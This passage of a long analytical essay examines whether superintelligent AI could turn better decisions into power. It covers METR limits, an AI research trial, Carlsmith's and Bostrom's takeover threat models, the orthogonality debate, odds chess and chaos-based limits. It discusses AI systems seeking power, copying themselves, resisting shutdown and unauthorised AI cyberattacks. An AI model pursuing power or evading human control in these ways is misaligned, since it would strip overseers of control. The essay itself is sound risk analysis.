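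METR has too few very long tasks to measure the strongest systems reliably. If a system succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time, h, lies beyond most of the data. The estimate of h then depends on a few tasks and the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. In May 2026, METR estimated h at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A higher estimate could therefore reflect a much better system or only a few lucky successes.

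METR's tasks also have definite criteria for success. In research, deciding what would count as success is much of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

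They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments. Its first ideas resembled the authors' own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and spent the remaining days defending the others.

For one paper, the AI had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. After its early attempts failed, it argued that no method of the kind it had been looking for would work, although a few failures were not enough to show this. The reviewer called the conclusion "a huge leap".

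The AI could ask other AI systems to review its drafts, and their reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The AI responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when it could have started again with a better experiment.

Both runs ended with over half of the $3,000 unspent, so more money probably wouldn't have helped. The study therefore separates judgement from resources unusually well. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Sol spent most of its budget before testing its preferred solution on a larger scale, and had spent all of it in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

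Two questions are a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, they published the reviews, and the criticisms of the datasets seem hard to explain by bias alone.

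The study also has no human baseline with the same deadline. The original authors had worked for months, and a good researcher with six days might have produced a poor paper too. A good researcher probably wouldn't have left half the budget unspent, but nobody has tested this.

### From puzzles to decisions

Skill at puzzles does not carry over fully to other decisions. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem about networks. But the system scored only 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can learn, and it failed to choose a sensible machine-learning experiment. Memory settings explain part of the low game score but not the poor choice of experiment. This combination would be very strange in a person, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such uneven ability from AI.

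Some skill has clearly spread beyond puzzles, though. Most AI forecasters use general language models with no specific training for the questions they answer. Within about a year, these forecasters went from doing much worse than professionals to nearly matching them. Astra also improved at mathematics at the same time as it improved on ARC-AGI-3.

But two abilities can improve together without one causing the other. Companies train each new model on more data of many kinds and don't publish a full list, so outsiders often can't tell which tasks are new to a model. People also write the search tools and instructions that the model uses. The cleanest experiment would be to train a copy of a model further on mathematics alone and then compare it with the original at forecasting, bargaining and running a shop, but none of the tests above does this.

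The nearest thing is a smaller contest that Metaculus runs between its own bots, which all get the same prompt. In early 2026, a bot using OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, averaged 8.5 points per question against the others, and one using GPT-5.2, from December 2025, averaged 8.6. Models had become much better at mathematics in those eight months, but these two scores show no clear gain in forecasting. The margins of error are more than plus or minus three points, so the contest could have missed a moderate gain. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3, which suggests that the newest model isn't always the best forecaster.

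The best current guess is that skill transfers well to tasks that resemble puzzles, with clear goals and quick feedback, and less reliably to tasks where the agent has to decide what is worth doing. Companies can train a model on millions of mathematics problems because a computer can mark the answers in seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a research plan was any good. This would explain why the AI in the research study was much better at running experiments than at choosing them. Persuasion fits the explanation less well, because changing somebody's mind is unlike solving an equation, though models get a lot of practice at writing things that people like.

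Some important decisions are missing from all these tests. No system had to keep a team of ten together for a year, or win a dispute against a rival who was studying its habits. The forecasting tournaments cover months rather than decades. Above all, nobody has tested whether an AI system can win people's trust over many years, as Rosa did by always paying her bills on time. A single conversation with a follow-up ten months later doesn't test this. A proper test would need the same system to deal with the same people for years, but AI companies currently replace their models every few months.

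## The argument from better decisions to power

People who warn about superintelligence often argue that a machine with much better judgement than ours could end up controlling a great deal. They put the argument in different ways, but its core is short:

1. Intelligence is whatever makes an agent's decisions effective at reaching its goals.
2. A superintelligence has far more intelligence than any human.
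3. Power helps an agent reach most goals.
4. So a superintelligence that pursued goals of its own could gain power.

Power here means the ability to cause large effects in the world, including when others resist. The conclusion is only about what a superintelligence could do, not whether anyone will build one, whether it would have goals of its own, or whether it would use power badly.

The third premise is plausible because someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to get rich can both use money, allies and legal authority. Some goals, such as living quietly in the country, are exceptions, and the drawbacks of seeking power can outweigh its benefits. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) defines power as roughly the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. This definition makes the third premise automatically true,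 but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, since a spare laptop and a good reputation would both count as power.

### Three readings of the same premises

On the outcome reading, intelligence is how fully an agent achieves its goals, whatever it started with. The second premise then means that a superintelligence achieves its goals far more fully than any human in nearly every kind of situation. Some of those situations are struggles for power, so it would usually win them. The conclusion follows, but only because this definition already counts success in such struggles as part of intelligence.

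The outcome version is very close to circular, because one could hardly have good reason to accept its premises without already accepting its conclusion. To know that a machine achieves its goals in nearly every situation, we would already have to know that it wins struggles for power. Anyone who doubts that it could win them has the same reason to doubt that it is superintelligent.

On the capacity reading, the second premise means that a superintelligence would do far better than any human with the same goals, resources and starting position. But an AI system wouldn't start in the same position as a president or a billionaire, because it has no office, no vote and no legal right to own property. The capacity version of the argument therefore also needs the premise that much better decisions can make up for the resources the system lacks, given its situation and the opposition it will meet.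 People often leave this premise out.

Suppose Rosa has £10,000 and an heir has £10 million. If her decisions earn 30 per cent a year and his earn 3 per cent, she overtakes him after about 30 years. If she could double her money every year, she would need between ten and eleven years. Both figures assume that she can keep up the same rate as her fortune grows, and that he doesn't use his money to stop her, for example by buying the building her shop is in and raising the rent.

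So the extra premise is true in some situations and false in others. AI systems have one advantage over a penniless newcomer, because their developers and customers routinely give them computers, internet access and sometimes a budget. In Project Vend, for example, Anthropic gave Claude a shop to run.

On the narrow definition, the second premise has the best evidence, since AI systems already solve research-level mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. But the first premise becomes the factual claim that skill at abstract problems makes decisions effective in general, which is doubtful. People with higher test scores are more likely to reach the top, but the scores leave most of the differences in success unexplained. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, can't justify assuming broad abilities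 beyond it.

A machine that was only good at abstract problems might still gain power by technical means, such as inventing a weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. But inventing something is different from controlling it. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs could do what nobody else could, yet the American government owned the bombs and decided where to drop them.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person ever?

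Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals, Stalin ranks highest. This is half of an objection he published in May 2026. Patel grants that today's most powerful leaders are competent and clever, but says that when people imagine a superintelligence, they don't picture a more extreme version of Trump.

The alternative is to define intelligence as skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. By that definition, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height. In the Swedish conscription records, however, chief executives stood out more for their cognitive scores than for their height, though running a large company isn't extreme power in Patel's sense.

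Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us about where power comes from, because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. Go starts with an empty board, so a much better player almost always wins, but in politics one side may start far ahead. In the real world, he argues, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Diplomacy is a slightly odd example here, since its players spend most of the game trying to win one another's trust.

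Companies currently make AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doesn't think that getting better at those tasks is strongly correlated with power. He doesn't deny that an AI system could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

Stalin's career is a good objection to the outcome reading. The capacity reading sets a leader's office aside, but we can't simply do that with Stalin's, because some of his power came from his own decisions. He was a shoemaker's son from Georgia who became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922 and used his control over appointments to fill the party with allies. He should get credit for those decisions under the capacity reading.

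It is hard to say how much credit Stalin's decisions deserve for his rise. Many ambitious revolutionaries wanted to lead the party, and one of them was likely to end up in charge even if they were all equally able. His victory is therefore weak evidence that he made better decisions than every rival. Deciding well "across a wide range of domains" ought to mean more than having one very successful career, and his victory is much weaker evidence that he would have made better decisions than a good doctor or engineer in most other situations.

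One of Patel's readers replied that intelligence can strongly influence power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. The reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. This is a fair point, because if power depends on charisma, a desire for power and a willingness to take risks as well as intelligence, the most powerful person will usually be strong in several of these traits without being the best in the world at any of them.

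Another reader objected that Patel treats intelligence as mainly scientific and technical ability, when power often depends on a wider set of abilities. The broad definition, however, counts the skill of winning people's trust as part of intelligence. *Human-level is not the limit* extends this reply to determination and courage, which some people think matter more for success. It argues that the processes that make future AI systems more intelligent can also improve these traits and any other mental trait that matters.

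That may be true in principle, but companies may still fail to train such traits, because patience with a difficult ally is much harder to grade than a mathematics answer.

The skill of earning trust is also different from trust itself, which is a resource, like Rosa's reputation with her suppliers. A machine with better social skills than any human would still start with no record of keeping its promises, and it might need years to build one. Authority is even harder to acquire by skill alone, because a country's laws may not allow a machine to hold office. The machine might get around this by advising an official, but then it would have to keep that official's confidence.

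### Species, copies and firms

Another common reply to Patel is that the gap between a superintelligence and a human would be more like the gap between two species than the one between Trump and a physicist. People control what happens to chimpanzees, and this seems to be because of our intelligence rather than our physical strength. If we built something that exceeded our intelligence by as much, our future might depend on its decisions.

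Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can influence many features of the AI systems they build, though that may not be enough.

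The comparison, like Yudkowsky's reply about guns and money, is also about many minds over a very long time. People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so the comparison is weak evidence about what one new machine could do in its first year.

Patel's critics reply that a single AI system can already be a group. One reader points out that a human alone on the savannah isn't very powerful but a large enough group is, and that an AI system can copy itself and transfer its memories to the copies. The reader also expects AI systems to communicate with each other much more easily than with humans. If power comes from getting many agents to work together, as Patel says, a machine might get most of the cooperation it needs from copies of itself.

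This is a clever reply because it accepts Patel's account of power. Copies would solve part of the problem, since a thousand of them could do the work of a large staff without needing to be persuaded that the project is worthwhile. But they would have no votes, and the computers they ran on would belong to somebody. To get more, they would still need other people's cooperation or would have to take them without permission.

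A reader of a repost of the Patel essay adds that AI could combine abilities that rarely occur in the same person. A great physicist may be an idiot about social matters. Trump has enormous authority but, in this reader's view, little sense of what physics and technology could do when combined with control over so much human labour. An AI system with the right training might understand both physics and politics, in which case comparing it with either person would underestimate it. So far, AI systems have done much better at physicists' work than at politicians'.

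Patel expects that "automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways", rather than that a single AI will outthink everyone. The two scenarios overlap, because a firm outcompetes its rivals largely by making better decisions about what to sell, whom to buy from and how much to charge. It then spends its profits on more staff, machines and advertising. This is how better decisions could make up for missing resources, an explanation the capacity version needs.

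His picture does change who ends up with the power. There would be many firms rather than one machine, and at least at first their legal owners would be people. Patel's example of Trevithick, the inventor who died poor, also suggests that if an AI system invents something valuable, most of the benefit may go to its owners or customers. It is much less clear whether those owners would understand their firms' decisions well enough to overrule them.

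### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separated intelligence from power a year earlier, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it harder to think clearly about advanced AI. They split intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power (the ability to modify one's environment). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

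*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between improvements in AI and effects on society. In a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argues that even capable systems can't exercise power in the real world unless people and institutions make certain choices.

For example, suppose a company develops an AI system that is better than any shop manager at ordering stock. Before the system controls any heaters, someone has to sell it, the shop's owner has to buy it, and Martin has to let it place orders without asking him. Any of them can refuse. This is a good explanation of why a high benchmark score doesn't immediately give an AI system power, and it is an objection to the extra premise that the capacity version needs.

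But each of these people may have a good reason to agree. If the system orders better than Martin, an owner who refuses to use it will lose money to one who uses it. Thousands of sensible decisions like this could give AI systems a great deal of control, even though nobody chose that result. And people don't always get to choose, since AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised.

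Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. This comparison is reasonable if the AI is a reliable assistant. But a superintelligence with its own goals might not help people trying to stop it, or might only pretend to. They would then have to rely on other AI systems, which might be weaker. So whether people with AI can keep up depends partly on how capable their most trustworthy AI is, which Narayanan and Kapoor take for granted.

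*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. We can partly check both predictions, and *AI is not normal technology* disputes them.

Neither prediction has clearly failed yet, but the forecasting one now looks fragile. The best AI systems are roughly level with professional forecasters, though they don't meaningfully outperform them. AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but the participants could give away only a £1 bonus. Persuading someone to give that up is some way short of persuading them to do something that would really hurt them.

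The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, gives a more general reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that claims about what it can't do no longer matter. Even if that happens, it would directly change only AI's capability. The reply also assumes that a capable enough machine could get around the choices of people and institutions. This is easier to believe if the gap in ability is very large, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute it, so it needs its own argument.

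### Müller and Cannon's charge

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) claim that the standard argument about AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

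Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means a greater degree of the general intelligence humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on our goals. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a fixed goal. Instrumental intelligence is fairly close to what the broad definition covers, since both leave out final goals.

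Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds if both premises are about general intelligence. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about that goal, decide that it was pointless and do something else. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with more general intelligence than a human couldn't do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be out of control. AlphaGo is far better than people at Go but threatens nobody, because it evaluates only positions on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off. In their comparison, it would have to think less like a foot soldier, who solves the problem he has been given, and more like a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to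 win the war.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list some thoughts it might have. People who warn about AI assume that it could decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or to kill everyone to improve its chances of winning. But they don't expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary, because a machine that can reason about things outside the game, such as bribery, should also be able to question whether winning matters.

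In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts but needn't accept them. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise isn't better when the number of wins is the same. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the machine may agree that keeping the promise is better and still care only about Go.

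He also explains why such a machine would usually keep its goal even after thinking about it. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and by that standard, keeping its present goal is nearly always better.

In exceptional cases, a machine has reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The machine changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Even this sophisticated reflection serves the original goal, and Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is the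 only kind that either premise requires.

He has the stronger argument on the charge of switching between senses of "intelligence", because a mind can be extremely flexible about how it pursues its goals without being flexible about the goals themselves. Müller and Cannon's own example of a general illustrates this. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so her wider view of the problem still serves a goal that she hasn't questioned.

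But Häggström admits that part of his case is a little circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips was never really its goal. This assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to act on. Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule this out, and he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. The assumption could also fail if AI systems were confused about their goals. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. Companies train AI systems rather than writing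 a goal into them, so these systems might be confused too.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the related accusation that writers defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is theoretically possible, but then treat it as a reason to think that hostile AI is likely. The warning is useful because showing that a machine could have any goal does not show how probable each goal is.

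None of this weakens the argument from better decisions to power much, since the orthogonality thesis isn't one of its premises. If a superintelligence thought carefully about its goals and decided to cure diseases, it would still have a use for money and allies and be no worse at getting them. Müller and Cannon's objection is mainly about whether we should expect the result to be bad, though they accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

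### Doing without the word

Carlsmith avoids most of these disputes by hardly using the word "intelligence". When he does call a machine more intelligent than humans, he means that it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He explicitly doesn't mean that it is better at "achieving objectives", which rules out the outcome reading. His argument is about AI systems with three properties:

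- They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.
- They plan as agents, which means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- They are strategically aware, because their models are good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or kept power over people.

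A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only a Go board, so it isn't strategically aware. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense, unless it wrote the plan to further some objective of its own.

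Carlsmith's list is much easier to check than a claim about overall intelligence. For instance, AI already matches elite debaters in text conversations but has done much worse at choosing research experiments, and nobody has properly tested it on long-term political strategy. Carlsmith doesn't need a single overall score, which these findings don't provide.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides his argument further. It separates the claim that a system has goals that conflict with ours from the claim that it seeks power, and adds the precondition that the system knows it is an AI and whether it is still in training. Researchers can test for each of these without first agreeing on what superintelligence is.

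Carlsmith's first property includes the word "power", but it isn't another circular definition, because which tasks give people power is an empirical question. He acknowledges that the answer can change. For example, hacking would be worth much less if every bank and ministry had excellent computer security, and a persuasive AI would give a political party no advantage if every other party had an equally persuasive one.

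Carlsmith's condition is also fairly weak. A system needs to be better than the best humans at only some of the tasks, so it could meet the condition well before it was superintelligent, and he accepts that some systems that met it might not be very threatening. In 2021, he thought it about 65 per cent likely that people could build and afford systems with all three properties by 2070. He thought it only about 5 per cent likely that such systems would permanently disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe by then, and raised this to more than 10 per cent a year later. The estimates for catastrophe are lower because it would also require, among other things, that people deploy dangerous systems and fail to correct the problems in time.

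Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar list of "cognitive superpowers". They are improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A system has one of these superpowers if it is good enough at the corresponding tasks. Bostrom argues that a machine with one superpower might use it to get others. For example, a machine that was brilliant at strategy but had no talent for programming could arrange for human programmers to improve it.

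This works better for some superpowers than for others. A machine that was superb at hacking could steal money but might still be unable to invent anything or keep an ally. The list is still useful because each item is a possible route to power, and we can ask how to block it. For example, a bank can improve its security, and a government can limit how much computing power one company controls. Bostrom's list already covers Patel's alternative, because Patel's automated firms would gain power by making money.

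### Which versions survive

The outcome version can't support a warning about any machine that people might build, because we would have to know that the machine was powerful before we could call it superintelligent. The narrow version has good evidence for its second premise but fails as a general argument. Someone could defend part of it by showing how a particular technical skill, such as hacking, would lead to power.

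The capacity version is still defensible if its defenders state the extra premise and argue for it. Carlsmith's form of it is the most useful because it replaces "much better decisions" with particular tasks. A critic can then say which task a machine would fail at, or which defence would stop it, instead of arguing about the example of Stalin.

The surviving versions are much more convincing when they conclude that an AI system would gain a little power than when they conclude it would gain a lot. An AI system could probably earn enough to rent its own computers if it made somewhat better decisions than an ordinary small business and somebody let it keep the profits. It wouldn't need to defeat anyone, and most people might not notice. To take control of a country, it would have to overcome an army, a police force and millions of people who wanted to stop it. Better decisions would help there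 too, but the evidence that they would be enough is much weaker.

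## What limits the gain from better decisions

An AI system with no money, allies or legal authority could gain power through much better decisions only if they can make up for what it lacks. That depends on the returns to better decisions, meaning how much more an agent achieves when its decisions improve by a given amount.

In noughts and crosses, a beginner gains a lot by learning to block two in a row, but further skill adds nothing once a player can always force a draw. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that there can also be little room to improve on humans when a task is so hard that even an unlimited mind would do badly at it. Guessing next week's lottery numbers is an extreme case. Chess is somewhere in between, and it lets us measure how much skill can make up for missing resources.

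### Chess without a queen

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that plays far better than any person. Its developers also run versions that start without a knight, a rook or the queen. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. For decades, people assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match in which the program gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman an extra knight and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. A chess forum post, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports the program's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. He lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, and drew a match of very fast games with an extra queen.

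The best test with slow games took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and played for prize money. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by Leela Chess Zero, reports that Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. That is 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and a normal player would need a rating of about 2321 to score that well against them. Leela therefore played at roughly the level of a minor master's title, even without the rook. In every game a human won, the human scored at least 97 per cent on a common measure of move quality.

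Leela also played without a rook against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, and performed like a player rated 2909. It played at about the same speed in both settings, so most of the gap of nearly 600 points comes from how long the humans had to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would score evenly against Leela with an extra knight, and a player rated about 2400 would do so with an extra rook.

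Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an even larger handicap. Leela played without its queen, its opponent played without a knight, and the organiser offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, finally won 20–14 after losing on his first day, and the runner-up lost 32–25. Leela often played for blocked positions in which its opponent couldn't see how to win without giving material back. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

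The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in these games playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. The program often has to make its position worse, for example by giving up two more pawns, to create chances for its opponent to go wrong. So it relies partly on a weakness in people. Without a queen, it would lose to an opponent who never made a serious mistake, however well it played.

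### From the board to the world

These results are good evidence that a large lead in resources isn't safe if its holder has to keep making difficult decisions quickly. An heir who has to approve twenty contracts a day, each with a much better negotiator on the other side, could lose a fortune without making an obviously stupid decision.

But chess doesn't let the stronger side use its resources in the ways that matter most outside the game. A player who is a queen up can't buy a second queen, ask ten friends for help, or refuse to play. A landlord who thinks Rosa is too clever for him can decline to renew her lease. The rules of chess also restrict the weaker side. Leela can't recruit its opponent's pieces, but an AI system might win over some of its opponent's staff.

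Leela has also had a lot of practice. By December 2025, its handicap versions had played over a million games on one website, and their developers had trained special networks and adjusted the settings along the way. Losing a game did Leela no harm. An AI system trying to take control of a company or a country couldn't practise against the real opponent a million times, and one failure might get it switched off. It could practise in a simulation, but this would help only to the extent that the simulation matched the people it would face.

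A draw may also be enough for whoever already has power. In Jerusalem, the humans had an extra rook and avoided defeat in 13 of the 31 games. That would be a disappointing result for a player with such an advantage, but it might satisfy a government that only wanted to stay in office. The number probably overstates how well the humans did a little, because Leela's settings make it accept early draws when the opening goes badly.

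### Chaos and the weather

Chess pieces stay where the players put them, and both players can see them all. Outside games, an agent has to act on imperfect measurements, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, the forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(Δ/ε)

days, where ε is the error in the first measurement and Δ is the largest error we can put up with. Suppose we measure a temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and a forecast is useless once it is 3.2 degrees out. The error can double five times, so the forecast lasts ten days.

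If we could measure a million times more precisely, we would gain 2 × log₂(1,000,000), or about 40 days. Another 40 days would take another millionfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, and conclude that a chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence. (Physicists usually write the formula as T = ln(Δ/ε)/λ, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow.)

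For the weather, even 40 days is probably far too generous. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as a single cloud, double faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Suppose an error the size of a country takes five days to spoil the forecast for a continent, an error half that size takes two and a half days to grow as large as a country, and each further halving of the size also halves the time. The total, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, never exceeds ten days. Instruments precise enough to gain the first five of these periods would allow a forecast of about 9.7 days, and perfect instruments would add less than eight hours. The physicist Tim Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, because reducing the initial error cannot extend the forecast past a fixed limit.

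Meteorologists widely accept the theory, though not Lorenz's own calculation. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains the main objection, which is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a kind of turbulence that doesn't fit them. More detailed simulations also point to a limit. In these, tiny disturbances grow quickly in areas of rising moist air and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks, according to Selz and Craig in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*. Heninger and Johnson say that present forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. If both figures are roughly right, a superintelligence would extend useful forecasts by only a few days, though the two-week figure comes from models and isn't a proven limit.

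Pinball is even harder to predict. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after twelve hits an error the size of an atom becomes more than two centimetres, nearly the width of the ball. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine hits.

Many decisions don't need forecasts of this kind. Rosa can't know in September whether it will snow on 14 January, but she can order heaters sensibly if she knows that one winter in three is cold. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They add that in other systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so old records may mislead.

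Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They found evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks, but say nobody knows how much it affects a person's overall behaviour.

Even then, an agent may not need to predict people far ahead. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's work, notes that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable. Controlling a chaotic system requires applying the right kind of signal faster than the errors grow. If Rosa hears her supplier hesitate on the phone, she can change her offer at once, so she only needs to guess his next reply. If she could send him only one letter, she would have to think much further ahead.

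Good pinball players use their flippers to control the ball, so they have less need to predict its path far ahead. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues more generally that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which normally swings chaotically but will stand upright if its support vibrates fast enough.

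These methods do get around the limit, but they require access. Someone has to let you reach the flippers or shake the pendulum, and nobody has equipment that could steer the weather over a continent. An AI system without resources might know exactly which push was needed but be unable to give it.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts discusses, think that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. If people using specialised AI already perform such tasks almost as well as possible, a superintelligence would have little advantage. This is plausible for plans that depend on one particular future. But someone who saves money, makes friends and keeps several options open can do well in many futures without knowing which one will happen.

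In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that we can easily predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat us, even though we can't predict its moves. The example shows that reaching a goal doesn't always require a predictable path, though chess involves no hidden information or chance.

### Calculation, logic and physics

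Some problems have a definite answer that takes too long to find. Suppose Rosa has to choose which of 60 products to stock, and some sell better together. There are 2<sup>60</sup> possible selections, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 36 years to check them all. A computer a million times faster would finish in under 20 minutes. But if the supplier added 20 products to the catalogue, the faster computer would need about 38 years. As with chaos, a millionfold improvement extends the limit by only a small fixed amount, in this case about 20 products.

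Rosa could start with the products that sold well last year, try a few swaps, and probably get close to the best possible profit without checking every combination. More generally, Genewein and colleagues point out that proofs of computational limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods tend to do well with far less computing.

Some of the limits are also conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It says roughly that for a standard type of logic puzzle, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. If one of them holds up, these puzzles are easier than most computer scientists assumed, but solving them could still take an impractically long time, even if that time grows less than exponentially.

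Genewein and colleagues list six groups of limits in a table, including computational hardness and logic, to make clear that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) combines such logical limits with chaos and concludes that a program can't, in general, calculate how far ahead it can predict. That could matter to an agent that has to decide when to trust its own forecasts, but people have the same problem and manage with rough estimates from experience.

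The table also includes the laws of physics, which look like a very distant limit and would hardly restrict a machine competing with human brains. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A computer running on 10 watts, the power of a light bulb, could therefore in principle erase about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second, far more than any present computer manages on that power.

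The other three groups are much closer to everyday life. Some processes run in real time and nobody can simulate them well enough to skip ahead, building things takes time and energy, and no agent can measure or control everything it wants to. But the table doesn't show which achievements are out of reach. Genewein and colleagues say we can't easily use it to predict whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

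### Waiting for experiments

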